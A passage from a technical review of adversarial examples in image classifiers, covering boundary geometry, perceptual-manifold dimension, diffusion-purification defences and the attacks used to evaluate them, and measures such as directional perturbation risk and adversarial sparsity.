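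Another objection to the off-surface account is that some adversarial examples lie on the surface. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli cite Stutz, Hein and Schiele's *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2019) for this finding and conclude that the account can't be the full explanation. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell discuss an earlier experiment on two high-dimensional spheres that had a similar result. They reply that the experiment used too few training points, and that adversarial examples remain even when a network classifies the whole surface correctly. Both findings can be true. A network may make some errors on the surface because it was trained on too little data, and others just off the surface because the data do not constrain it there.

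### Are they the directions that the network uses to classify?

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that networks are vulnerable along certain directions because they use those directions to recognise classes. Starting from the shared curved directions, they found a set for each class. Moving images along a class's positively curved directions pushed them into that class, usually whichever way they moved, and moving them along its negatively curved directions pushed them out. Moving them along flat directions had almost no effect.

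One of the directions for "frog" is a pattern of diamond-shaped stripes. Adding these stripes faintly to a picture of a deer made the network classify it as a frog, and the same happened with many other pictures.

They supported the argument with three further experiments:

1. They deleted everything in each image except its components along selected directions. A relatively small number of the most curved directions was often enough for the network to classify images nearly as accurately as before, while the flattest directions were of little use.
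2. They measured how much of several kinds of adversarial perturbation lay in the same subspaces. The subspaces that were most useful for classification also contained most of the perturbations.
3. They confined an attack called DeepFool, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, to one subspace at a time. It needed only small perturbations where the subspace contained directions that the network used to classify, and much larger ones elsewhere.

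Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because gradient-based attacks follow the directions along which class scores change fastest, and a network can use a direction to classify only if its scores change along it. The first experiment is more informative because it uses ordinary images. If the scores had been sensitive to directions that contain nothing useful about the class, deleting everything else would have ruined the network's accuracy.

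If Jetley and colleagues are right, a defence that removes the vulnerable directions should also lower accuracy. They tested this by shrinking 2,000 ImageNet photographs and then enlarging them before passing them to AlexNet, an early deep network. Resizing removes fine detail, including part of each adversarial perturbation. The last three columns show how often the attack changed the label with the perturbation at its original size and after the perturbation was enlarged.

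| Photographs shrunk to | Accuracy | Original attack | 3 times the size | 10 times the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (unchanged) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 150 pixels | 53.5% | 35.6% | 77.9% | 95.7% |
| 100 pixels | 48.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 88.3% |

Shrinking the photographs blocked more than half of the original attacks but lowered accuracy. Enlarging the attacks tenfold restored most of their success, and they were still less than 2% as long as the image vectors. An attack designed for the shrunken photographs did not need this enlargement.

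Jetley and colleagues conclude that suppressing the network's response to these directions must reduce accuracy. But a network can become more robust without losing much accuracy. In experiments by Paiton and colleagues, adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images from 95% to 91%, but raised its accuracy under l2 attacks of size 0.25 from 2% to 80%. Adversarial training can change which directions a network uses, whereas shrinking the images only removes some of them.

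*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a related explanation. As Salvatore and colleagues summarise it, networks rely on "non-robust features", which predict the class well but which people can't see. An attacker can reverse such a feature without visibly changing the picture.

This account and the off-surface account could both be partly right. Fawzi and colleagues found that two images differ very little along the shared curved directions, less than they would by chance, so a small step along one of them can already be unusual for real data. If those directions nevertheless reveal the class, as the experiments by Jetley and colleagues suggest, the network has learned to amplify a faint signal. An attacker can then overwhelm that signal with a small perturbation that also moves the image away from the data.

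### Are the regions that networks assign to each class too large?

Salvatore and colleagues proposed another explanation in March 2026. They argue that a network confidently assigns so many meaningless images to each class that every picture is close to some of them. A network's "perceptual manifold" for a class is their term for all the images it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They call the mismatch between the manifold's dimension and that of the class's natural images "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

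Each sample from a perceptual manifold starts as an image of random noise. The image is repeatedly changed in the direction that raises the network's confidence in the chosen class, with pixel values clipped to the valid range, until confidence passes 90%. Up to a million such samples are used to estimate the manifold's dimension in two ways.

The participation ratio measures how many perpendicular directions the samples spread along. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal axes, it is

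(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 2, because one axis dominates.

The other estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. In m dimensions, the chance that the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first is μ^(−m). The second neighbour is therefore at least 10% further away about 39% of the time in 10 dimensions, but less than 0.01% of the time in 100. The number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with m, so the figures for networks are only lower bounds.

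For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. For an ordinarily trained ImageNet network, it was above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. For CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, the ratio exceeded 135,000 both for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

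An earlier experiment is consistent with very large class regions. Fawzi and colleagues took pairs of points that an ImageNet network gave the same label and looked for a path between them that stayed within the class. They always found one, even when one point was a photograph and the other was altered random noise.

### Does a lower dimension go with more robustness?

Salvatore and colleagues predict from their hypothesis that networks with lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds will have higher robust accuracy, and that random images will be further from those manifolds. They tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. The networks' robust accuracy against l-infinity attacks of 8/255 ranged from 0% to over 70%.

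Both predictions held. The average participation ratio fell to about 250 in the most robust networks, which is still about 25 times the figure for natural images. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratio was 133 for dogs and 80 for deer. Samples for these two classes looked recognisably like the animals, while samples from high-dimensional manifolds looked like noise. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

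All 18 networks take inputs with 3,072 coordinates, so input size can't explain why some are more robust than others.

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to show why dimension might matter. They represent a perceptual manifold as a d′-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among the D coordinates of the image. Each of the D − d′ missing dimensions adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image, so the distance falls as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The latter is still a distance of about 7, while typical l2 attacks have a budget of 0.5, so the model gives the right trend but doesn't explain why adversarial perturbations are so small.

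### What would count against exponential misalignment?

A network with high robust accuracy and a nearly full-dimensional perceptual manifold would be the clearest counterexample. One of the 18 networks comes fairly close, with 43% robust accuracy and participation ratios of 1,397 for dogs and 3,016 for frogs. A network can evidently become considerably more robust while the measured dimension of some classes hardly changes.

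The measurements are also hard to interpret. A network's confidence varies continuously with the pixel values, so any image above the 90% threshold can change slightly in every direction and stay above it. Strictly speaking, every nonempty perceptual manifold therefore has all 3,072 dimensions. The estimates describe how widely the samples spread, which depends on both the region and how the search finds them.

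The starting noise probably accounts for much of the result in ordinary networks. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 130,800 for ImageNet, almost the same as the reported values. The search apparently changed the noise so little that the samples remained spread in nearly every direction. This supports the claim that confident regions lie close to almost any image, but it also means the two predictions are not independent tests, because samples that move only a short distance keep the high dimension of the noise.

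The measured distances also differ from the boundary distance γ. For the most robust networks, the search moved an l2 distance of about 24 (a squared distance of about 600), and searches from natural images gave only slightly smaller distances. But the adversarially trained network that Paiton and colleagues tested made errors within a distance of 2 on 97% of images. The search has to reach 90% confidence in a chosen class and does not look for the shortest route, while an adversarial example only needs to be given the wrong label.

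The threshold also makes networks harder to compare. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to test images that they classify correctly, so many real photographs are outside their own perceptual manifolds. Standard networks often give at least 95%. A 90% threshold therefore selects points with unusually high confidence in a robust network but typical confidence in a standard one. For CLIP, the threshold is a similarity score of 0.6, about twice what natural images usually score for a simple description.

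None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension of its perceptual manifolds, so the correlation does not show that a lower dimension causes robustness. Training a network to lower the dimension directly would be a better test. A simpler check is to divide all of an existing network's class scores by a positive constant. This would change the network's confidence, and therefore which images count as part of each perceptual manifold, without changing any predicted labels. If the measured dimension changed substantially, differences in confidence could account for part of the correlation with robust accuracy.

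## How close to the worst direction must a perturbation come to succeed?

With a single flat boundary, a perturbation of size ε succeeds exactly when its angle to the worst direction is at most arccos(γ/ε). Real boundaries curve, and many images have several nearby, so the change from success to failure may be less sharp. Researchers have tested this by mixing noise into a direction that an attack found, while keeping the size of the perturbation fixed.

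### Turning a random direction towards an attack

Liu and Wei ran such a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and an ordinarily trained classifier. For each image, they:

1. used PGD to find an adversarial perturbation a;
2. drew 100 random perturbations r with the same l2 length as a;
3. formed the mixtures αa + (1 − α)r and rescaled each one to that length, so that α = 0 gives pure noise and α = 1 gives the attack;
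4. recorded, at each α, the share of the 100 mixtures that the classifier still labelled correctly.

Accuracy fell abruptly for most images as α rose. Liu and Wei define the slope of the fall as one divided by the change in α that takes accuracy from 75% to 25%. A steady decline from 100% at α = 0 to 0% at α = 1 would have a slope of 2. The measured slopes had a mean of 8.9, which corresponds to a change in α of about 0.11. Accuracy fell more gradually for a small group of images that random noise alone often pushed into the wrong class.

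An exact cap predicts a much steeper fall. Suppose that a points in the worst direction. A random direction's component c along a has a standard deviation of 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image, and directions with a larger c enter the cap at a smaller α. To a close approximation, a mixture enters when

α/(1 − α) = T − c, where T = (γ/ε)/√(1 − (γ/ε)²).

The middle half of a normal distribution spans 1.35 standard deviations, so accuracy falls from 75% to 25% while α/(1 − α) rises by 0.024. In terms of α, the slope is about 41(1 + T)².

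| | Slope | Change in α |
|---|---|---|
| Exact cap, ε = 2γ | 102 | 0.010 |
| Exact cap, ε = 5γ | 60 | 0.017 |
| Exact cap, ε = 10γ | 50 | 0.020 |
| Exact cap, limit for very large ε | 41 | 0.024 |
| Measured mean | 8.9 | 0.11 |

The measured change is therefore at least four and a half times as gradual as it could be around an exact cap. Accuracy around an exact cap would fall from 75% to 25% within 1.4 degrees of rotation, while the measured fall takes between 7 and 13 degrees, depending on the α at which it happens.

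The slope is far below 41, which is evidence that the boundary is not flat. Liu and Wei treat the slope being finite as a sign of a slight departure from flatness, but even a perfectly flat boundary gives a finite slope, because random directions are not exactly perpendicular to the attack.

Some of the gap may come from the attack. PGD increases the loss rather than finding the nearest boundary point, so its direction can differ from the worst one. If the two directions were 60 degrees apart at ε = 10γ, a flat boundary would give a slope of about 29. A slope of 8.9 would require an angle of more than 80 degrees. Curvature and extra boundaries, both of which Paiton and colleagues found around CIFAR-10 images, probably explain much of the gap. They make the outcome depend on which random direction is in the mixture, whereas in the cap model movement parallel to the boundary has no effect.

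### When an attack aims at the wrong cap

A misaligned perturbation can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Liu and Wei studied this in defences that use diffusion models, networks trained to generate images by removing noise a little at a time. DiffPure, the best-known of these defences, adds random noise to an incoming image, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the purified image to an ordinary classifier. Its designers hoped this would remove the adversarial perturbation along with the noise.

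DiffPure draws new noise every time, so an attacker computes gradients with one set of random draws and then faces another. Liu and Wei fixed the random seeds so that the attack and the test used the same draws. They also tried expectation over transformation (EOT), the usual method for attacking random defences, which averages the gradient over several draws (they used 15).

| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
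|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Attack and test use different draws | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Attack averages over draws (EOT) | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Attack and test use the same draws | 23.7% | 29.5% |

The l-infinity budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The ImageNet attack left the purifier out of the gradient calculation because exact gradients would have taken too long to compute. A stronger attack might push accuracy below 29.5%.

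Once the draws are fixed, the purifier and the classifier together act as a deterministic classifier, with its own worst direction and cap around each image. A different seed gives a different classifier, with a different cap. Liu and Wei found that perturbations made under two different seeds had a mean correlation of 0.08. This correlation is essentially the cosine of the angle between the perturbations, so they were about 85 degrees apart. If both perturbations changed every pixel value by the full budget, they would have the same sign at 54% of the values.

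If the boundary is flat and lies at distance γ, a perturbation with a cosine of 0.08 to the worst direction succeeds only with a budget of at least 12γ. Averaging over draws raised the mean correlation to 0.17, which lowers the required budget to about 6γ. An attacker who knows the draws needs a budget of only γ. An image whose boundary distance is a third of the budget would therefore survive the first two attacks and count as robust, even though its cap of successful directions has a half-angle of 70 degrees.

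To check this explanation, Liu and Wei made perturbations under one fixed random seed and tested them under another. Accuracy was 77.4% on CIFAR-10 and 66.3% on ImageNet, close to the accuracy when the random draws were not controlled.

The angle does not fully explain the damage, however. Liu and Wei also mixed the fixed-seed attack with random noise, as in the rotation test. Attacks made without knowledge of the draws did more damage than these mixtures at the same correlation with the fixed-seed attack. These attacks evidently also exploited weaknesses outside that one cap, which Liu and Wei attribute to the boundary's nonlinear shape.

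### What protection remains when the draws are known?

The remaining 23.7% comes from a real effect of purification. With the draws fixed, the diffusion model shrank a cloud of slightly perturbed CIFAR-10 images from an l2 radius of 1.00 to 0.24. The perturbation therefore reaches the classifier at about a quarter of its original size, which has about the same effect as quadrupling γ. By contrast, changing the draws for a single image spread its purified versions over a radius of 3.28.

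Liu and Wei used this shrinkage to predict robust accuracy. They measured boundary distances for the classifier alone, around the purified images, and counted how many exceeded the shrunken budget. The predictions came fairly close for three versions of the purifier:

| Purifier | Size of perturbation after purification | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added, then removed with further random draws | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
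| Noise removal only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Noise added, then removed deterministically | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The shrinkage also depends on direction. Liu and Wei's analysis suggests that a diffusion model strongly shrinks changes that lead away from natural images but largely preserves changes from one natural-looking image to another. An attacker might therefore do well with changes that keep the image natural-looking. Kassis and colleagues introduced an attack in 2025, DiffBreak, that uses smooth patterns close to the statistics of natural images. According to *TARO* (2026), it reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This result is consistent with Liu and Wei's analysis, but it is not comparable with the figures above because DiffBreak is not limited to the usual norm budgets.

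### Is it fair to give the attacker the random draws?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, independently proposed the same test. They consider it realistic if the attacker knows the seed or the initial state of the random number generator. One of their purifiers used random draws both when adding noise and when removing it, and it lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew both sets of draws. Another used random draws only when adding noise, and an attacker who knew those draws could defeat it. They conclude that randomness mainly hides the most effective direction from the attacker. Even a perfect estimate of the average gradient can point away from the best direction for a particular draw.

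Most attackers will not know the draws. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, instead define the defence as the average of its predictions over all possible draws, so the average gradient is the right one to follow. They attacked this defence with exact gradients through the whole purification process, whereas earlier attacks often approximated those gradients to save memory. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

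| Purifier | Purified copies averaged per prediction | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete-time diffusion | 1 | 85.7% | 40.2% |
| Discrete-time diffusion | 50 | 92.9% | 35.3% |
| Continuous-time diffusion | 1 | 89.0% | 45.7% |
| Continuous-time diffusion | 50 | 93.3% | 42.8% |

Averaging 50 copies made the classifier more accurate on clean images but easier to attack. Averaging makes the predictions nearly deterministic, so the attacker computes the perturbation against nearly the same classifier that it is later tested on.

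These results suggest that hidden draws account for less of the apparent robustness than Liu and Wei's figures imply. Their averaged attack left 59.3% accuracy, whereas Du and colleagues lowered accuracy to 40.2% on a similar purifier, also without knowing the test draws. So roughly 19 of the 36 points between 59.3% and 23.7% probably reflect too weak a search. *ADBM* (2024) supports this, reporting 45.8% accuracy for DiffPure under an attack that used exact gradients and averaged over many draws.

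The appropriate figure depends on whether the attacker knows the draws. It is about 24% if they do and about 40% if they don't, both far below the 70.6% that the DiffPure paper originally reported.

### Adding noise that leans towards an attack

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, turned the idea of mixing an attack with noise into a measure, the directional perturbation risk. It works as follows:

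1. Run an attack on x to get a perturbation δ, and divide δ by its l2 length to get the direction v.
2. Draw a list z of d independent standard normal numbers, and form κv + z. The number κ controls how strongly the noise leans towards v.
3. Rescale the result to the size of δ and add it to x.
4. The directional perturbation risk is the probability that the classifier mislabels this input.

At κ = 0, the perturbation is random noise, and as κ grows, it approaches the attack. Rossolini estimated the risk for each of 2,000 ImageNet images from 256 draws, then averaged the estimates.

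κ is easier to picture as an angle. The random part z has a length of about √d and is nearly perpendicular to v, so the cosine of the angle between the biased noise and v is about

κ/√(d + κ²).

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, so √d is 388. At κ = 68, the cosine is 0.17 and the angle from v is 80 degrees. Individual draws rarely differ from this angle by more than 0.3 degrees, so the draws at each value of κ in effect cover only a thin ring of directions around v.

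The table compares attacks on ResNet-50 at an l2 budget of 1. MI-FGSM is a many-step attack with momentum, so each step also follows the gradients of earlier steps. At each step, Rossolini's directional noisy attack averages gradients from ten noisy points around its current direction.

| Attack | Success rate | κ at which average risk reaches 25% | Angle at that κ | Average risk at κ ≈ 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
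| FGSM, one step | 80.1% | 39 | 84.3° | 11.7% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 96.6% | 69 | 79.9° | 5.6% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 99.9% | 68 | 80.1° | 5.3% |
| MI-FGSM, 10 steps | 97.9% | 34 | 85.0° | 11.3% |
| Directional noisy attack, 10 steps | 95.7% | 31 | 85.4° | 12.8% |

PGD with 20 steps succeeded almost every time, but random noise had to be concentrated around PGD's direction with κ = 68 before a quarter of the draws caused errors. That quarter is an average over images. If each image's adversarial directions formed an exact cap centred on v, a quarter of the images would be misclassified on nearly every draw and the rest almost never.

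Rossolini concludes that PGD exploits extremely narrow neighbourhoods. They are narrow in the sense that random noise will never reach them. The component of random noise along the attack's direction has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so κ is roughly the number of standard deviations by which the biased noise departs from chance, which here is 68. The neighbourhoods are still wide in angle, since noise at 80 degrees to the attack has only 3% of its squared length along the attack's direction.

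For the same reason, κ values can't be compared between image sizes. On a CIFAR-10 network at an l2 budget of 0.5, 20-step PGD needed a κ of only 18, but with 3,072 coordinates this corresponds to an angle of 72 degrees.

### Why might a one-step attack find a wider region?

FGSM succeeded less often than PGD, but noise that leaned towards FGSM's direction caused more errors than noise that leaned towards PGD's. This may be because FGSM follows the gradient at the clean input, which points towards the nearest boundary if that boundary is almost flat. PGD's later steps follow gradients further from the input, and can succeed because of curvature that exists only along a particular path.

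If the boundary is flat, biased noise succeeds more easily the better v aligns with the worst direction. The κ values would then imply that the component of PGD's 20-step direction along the worst direction is only 58% as large as FGSM's.

For a fixed direction and a flat boundary, doubling the l2 budget should halve the required cosine and roughly halve κ. When Rossolini raised the budget from 1 to 2, κ fell from 39 to 25 for FGSM but only from 68 to 56 for 20-step PGD, and it rose from 69 to 75 for 5-step PGD. PGD probably used the larger budget to find a different direction, less closely aligned with the direction to the nearest boundary.

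The number of steps does not by itself determine κ. MI-FGSM took ten steps and had a 97.9% success rate and a low κ. It also took smaller steps than PGD, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of momentum. On ViT-B, which has a different architecture, FGSM and 20-step PGD needed almost the same κ (110 and 116). The directional noisy attack leads partly because Rossolini designed it to raise this kind of risk.

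Rossolini's results under l-infinity show a larger gap, with κ = 52 for FGSM and 244 for PGD with 20 steps at 4/255. These results are harder to interpret because the method scales the noise by its largest entry. The largest of 150,528 normal numbers is usually between four and five in absolute value, so most pixels change by less than a quarter of the budget. The noise is therefore much shorter in l2 than an attack that changes every pixel by the full amount.

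### Are attacks a good test of safety under chance disturbances?

Engineers often use adversarial attacks to test systems that face no attacker, assuming that a system which survives the worst perturbation will also survive accidental ones. This assumption is sound for accidental perturbations within the attack's budget. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) states that worst-case robustness gives the strongest guarantee within a given threat model, meaning a stated set of allowed perturbations. If no perturbation within the budget succeeds, random noise within the budget cannot succeed either. A failed attack is some evidence, but not proof, that no such perturbation succeeds.

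A successful attack does not imply that noise biased towards its direction will often succeed. On ResNet-50, the 20-step attack succeeded on 99.9% of images, but noise with κ ≈ 20 towards the attack's direction caused errors only 5.3% of the time. Rossolini proposes κ = d^(1/4), which is about 20 for these photographs, as a reference point where biased noise is still statistically similar to random noise. Part of the evidence is that images at high risk under random noise also tend to be at high risk when κ is small, though this relationship weakens quickly as κ grows. But random noise would have as large a component along a given direction as noise with κ ≈ 20 with a probability of only about 10^-86.

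Attacks may still be useful for comparing models. At an l2 budget of 1, FGSM's success rate put Rossolini's four ImageNet networks in the same order as its directional perturbation risk at the reference κ:

| Network | FGSM success rate | Average risk at κ ≈ 20 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.0% | 18.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 11.7% |
| WideResNet-101 | 73.2% | 9.4% |
| ViT-B | 40.4% | 6.2% |

Both columns use the same attack directions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests would be. The 20-step attack's success rate was much less informative because it was at least 99.7% for three of the four networks.

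*Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) cites several studies in which methods for improving worst-case robustness also helped against average-case perturbations. But a developer who relies only on attack success could still give up accuracy to prevent errors that would never occur by chance.

A more basic objection is that norm-bounded perturbations, which are small additions to pixel values, cannot represent many accidental disturbances, such as changes in lighting or weather, or the rotation of an object (*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, 2025). Tests with random noise of a fixed size have the same limitation. They also require the tester to choose a noise distribution, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) notes that the true distribution is rarely known in practice.

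Directional perturbation risk partly addresses this uncertainty by testing noise biased in a harmful direction. It would be most relevant if real disturbances had such a bias, but the limited evidence, such as the small image shifts that Fawzi and colleagues measured, suggests they often don't.

A network's confidence may help identify the images most at risk. At κ = 5, Rossolini found that most images with a high directional perturbation risk had been classified with low confidence, and that high-confidence images were almost never at risk. At κ = 50, many high-confidence images were at risk, so confidence is a much poorer guide to what an attacker could do.

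Noise spread evenly over all directions begins to cause frequent errors at an l2 size of roughly γ√d, where γ is the boundary distance, so for this noise an attack's estimate of γ is more useful than its success rate. To estimate γ, a tester needs an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, which a standard PGD attack does not do. To measure errors under fog or rotation, the tester has to try foggy or rotated images.

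## How can the coverage of successful directions be measured?

The obvious way to measure coverage is to draw random directions, apply each one at the full budget, and count how many change the label. This works well if at least a few directions in a thousand succeed. For much smaller shares the count is almost always zero, and zero successes in N draws only shows, with 95% confidence, that the share is below about 3/N. With a flat boundary, the share is roughly 10^-8 at 10γ and 10^-29 at 5γ, and with a million draws one can't distinguish these shares from each other or from zero. Olivier and Raj rule out plain sampling under l2 for this reason.

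They also reject grading models by which attacks each one survives, because gradient masking would let a model that resists FGSM but not PGD score better than it should.

### Estimating a tiny share in stages

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate the share itself with a method called adaptive multi-level splitting. It replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones:

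1. Score each perturbed input by its highest wrong-class score minus the score of the correct class. The result is negative as long as the label is right.
2. Draw N random perturbations and find the level that the top tenth of them reach.
3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps, undoing any step that takes it below the level.
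5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level each time, until the level reaches zero. The estimated share is the product of the fractions that survived.

Estimating a share of 2 × 10^-29 takes 29 rounds, which is feasible, whereas plain sampling would need more than 10^28 draws. The procedure would never end on a fully robust input, so Webb and colleagues stop it and report zero once the running product falls below a chosen threshold.

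The method needs no gradients, and it produces misclassified examples as it runs. But because it moves by random steps, later rounds will probably miss a small, separate region of errors if no early survivor lies near it, and the estimate will then be too low. The estimates are also hard to check. *SCARCE* (2026) tests newer estimators of this kind on MNIST, using a million plain random draws per image as ground truth, and these can't confirm shares much below one in a million.

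### Measuring an angle instead

Adversarial sparsity avoids the tiny numbers by measuring how far an attack must stray from a random direction before it succeeds. For l2 attacks, Olivier and Raj define it as follows:

1. Draw a direction u uniformly at random.
2. Find the smallest angle α for which the cap of half-angle α around u contains a successful direction.
3. Average α over all u.

These caps are centred on random directions, unlike the cap of successes around the worst direction. In symbols, the sparsity of an input x at budget ε is

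AS(x, ε) = average over u of the smallest angle between u and any v in S(ε).

The angle is in radians. Sparsity is 0 if every direction succeeds and π/2 (about 1.57) if only one does. In principle, a higher value means that fewer directions succeed.

For l-infinity attacks, the measurement starts from a random corner of the cube, which raises or lowers each pixel value by ε, and a random ordering of the coordinates. The attack may change the signs of the first m coordinates in that order, while the rest keep the signs of the starting corner. Sparsity is the average of the smallest m that lets the attack succeed, so it ranges from 0 to the number of coordinates, n = d.

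Suppose an image has three pixels and the only successful corner is (+, +, +). If the starting corner is (+, −, −) and the order is pixel 2, pixel 3, pixel 1, the attack succeeds once it is allowed to change two coordinates. With the order 3, 1, 2, it needs all three, even though pixel 1 already had the right sign. Averaging over random orders prevents any pixel from counting more than the others.

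### Running the search

No one can compute these minimum angles exactly, so Olivier and Raj estimate them with a constrained form of PGD. After each gradient step, the l-infinity version resets every coordinate that the attack may not change. The l2 version limits both the perturbation's length and its angle from u. If the angle exceeds α, it rotates the perturbation back towards u to the edge of the cap, then rescales it. The projection formula printed in the paper doesn't rotate the perturbation far enough, but the error is small when the perturbation is only slightly outside a narrow cap.

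A binary search then finds the smallest angle at which the constrained attack succeeds. It starts with the range from 0 to π and runs the attack at the midpoint, π/2. If the attack succeeds, the search continues in the lower half of the range; otherwise, it continues in the upper half. Ten steps narrow the range to about 0.003 radians.

Olivier and Raj use 100 random directions per input, ten search steps and 20 PGD iterations per step, for a total of 20,000 gradient calculations per input. Because a graphics card can process the 100 directions together, this takes a few seconds for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They found this measurement faster than a default run of AutoPGD, one of AutoAttack's components, on an input with no adversarial example. The main bottleneck is that the search steps have to run one after another. Testing several angles at once in each round would shorten the search.

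### How precise is the estimate?

For a single input, the angle varied little between random directions, with a standard deviation consistently below 0.022. Olivier and Raj conclude that 100 directions give the average to within ±0.002 with 95% confidence. But their formula, 1.96 × 0.022/√100, gives a margin of ±0.0043, about twice as large.

The variation is small because of the geometry of the sphere, not the particular network. Turning u by some angle changes its angular distance from the nearest success by at most that angle, and on a high-dimensional sphere, any quantity that changes this slowly is almost constant. However the successes are arranged, the standard deviation of this distance can't exceed 1/√(d − 1), which is 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image. A standard deviation estimated from 100 draws is uncertain by about 7%, which could account for some values near 0.022. The limit falls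 as d grows, so larger images don't need more directions.

Sparsity varies far more between inputs. For an ordinarily trained network, Olivier and Raj found a standard deviation over 100 inputs of 0.144 under l2 and 52.8 coordinates under l-infinity. Averaging over 1,000 inputs, as they do for their main results, therefore leaves a 95% margin of about ±0.009 under l2, mostly from the choice of inputs. The spread was larger for adversarially trained networks. When comparing two models, the margin for the average matters more than the margin for a single input.

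### Inputs that no attack can break

If S(ε) is empty, no angle is large enough and sparsity has no natural value. Olivier and Raj exclude these robust inputs and report the average over the rest, which they call residual sparsity, alongside robust accuracy. They also mention assigning robust inputs the maximum value, π or n. For a model that is robust on half of its inputs and has an average sparsity of 0.3 on the others, using π would raise the reported average from 0.3 to 1.72, which would mostly reflect robust accuracy.

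Leaving out robust inputs can also make comparisons misleading, because the averages for two models may then cover different inputs. Suppose an attack can break a model on three inputs, with sparsities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. If further training makes the third input fully robust and changes nothing else, residual sparsity drops from 0.4 to 0.25, although the model has improved. A fair comparison would use only inputs on which the attack can break both models.

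### From sparsity to a number of successes

Olivier and Raj justify the measure by linking it to the number of successful perturbations. Under l-infinity, suppose that k of the 2^n corners succeed and that these are scattered at random:

1. An attack that may change m coordinates can reach 2^m corners.
2. A given success is out of reach with probability 1 − 2^(m−n), so all k are out of reach with probability (1 − 2^(m−n))^k.
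3. The expected sparsity is the sum of these probabilities from m = 0 to m = n − 1.

The attack's first success is expected when 2^m is about 2^n/k, or m = n − log₂ k. The exact sum stays within about one coordinate of this value. Doubling the number of scattered successes therefore lowers sparsity by roughly one coordinate. Olivier and Raj prove looser limits, from (n − log₂ k)/4 to about n − log₂ k + 1.6.

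They also give a counterexample in which a perturbation succeeds whenever it brightens the bottom-left pixel, so half of all corners are successes. Sparsity is zero for half of the starting corners. For the others, it is the number of coordinates the attack changes, in random order, before it reaches that pixel, which is about n/2 on average. For a CIFAR-10 image, the average sparsity over all starting corners is about 768. If the same number of successes were scattered at random, it would be about 0.8.

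The counterexample is much weaker under l2. If the successful directions fill a hemisphere, nearly all the other directions lie within a few degrees of its edge, because most directions are almost perpendicular to any given direction. The sparsity would then be only 0.007 radians.

Successes near a real boundary are clustered rather than scattered, which can change the l-infinity figure enormously. In the CIFAR-10 example with an even gradient at five times the l-infinity boundary distance, a corner succeeds if at least 60% of its signs are right. A random corner has about half of them right. To get from 50% to 60%, the attack must be allowed to change a fifth of all coordinates, or 614, because only about half of those have the wrong sign. The actual share of successful corners is about 4 × 10^-29. If successes with that share were scattered, the sparsity would be about 94. Under the same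 assumption, a sparsity of 614 would imply a share of about 10^-185.

The same reasoning works for less even gradients. An attacker who can change only m random pixel values out of n needs about n/m times the usual l-infinity budget, according to the scaling law of Godfrey and colleagues. The remaining coordinates have random signs and largely cancel out. If the boundary is flat, l-infinity sparsity is therefore about nγ∞/ε, where γ∞ is the l-infinity distance to the boundary.

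### What does the l2 figure measure?

For l2, Olivier and Raj derive a similar formula for k scattered directions, though the printed version omits a factor of one half in the share of the sphere that a cap covers. The number of isolated successful directions has little effect on sparsity. On a CIFAR-10 image, one such direction gives a sparsity of 1.57 radians, and a hundred million would lower it by only about 0.1 radians.

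In practice, successful directions form patches, so Olivier and Raj also consider k separate caps of equal half-angle β. They call β the local adversarial radius, and it describes how far a typical successful perturbation must be rotated before it fails. Replacing isolated points with caps lowers sparsity by at most β. They conclude that comparing the sparsity of two models is like comparing the sizes of their adversarial sets if the local radii are similar. They assume similar radii in their experiments and suggest measuring β as an extension.

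A calculation that they do not make suggests that β matters far more than k. Suppose there is a single flat boundary at distance γ:

1. The successful directions form a cap around the worst direction w, with half-angle arccos(γ/ε).
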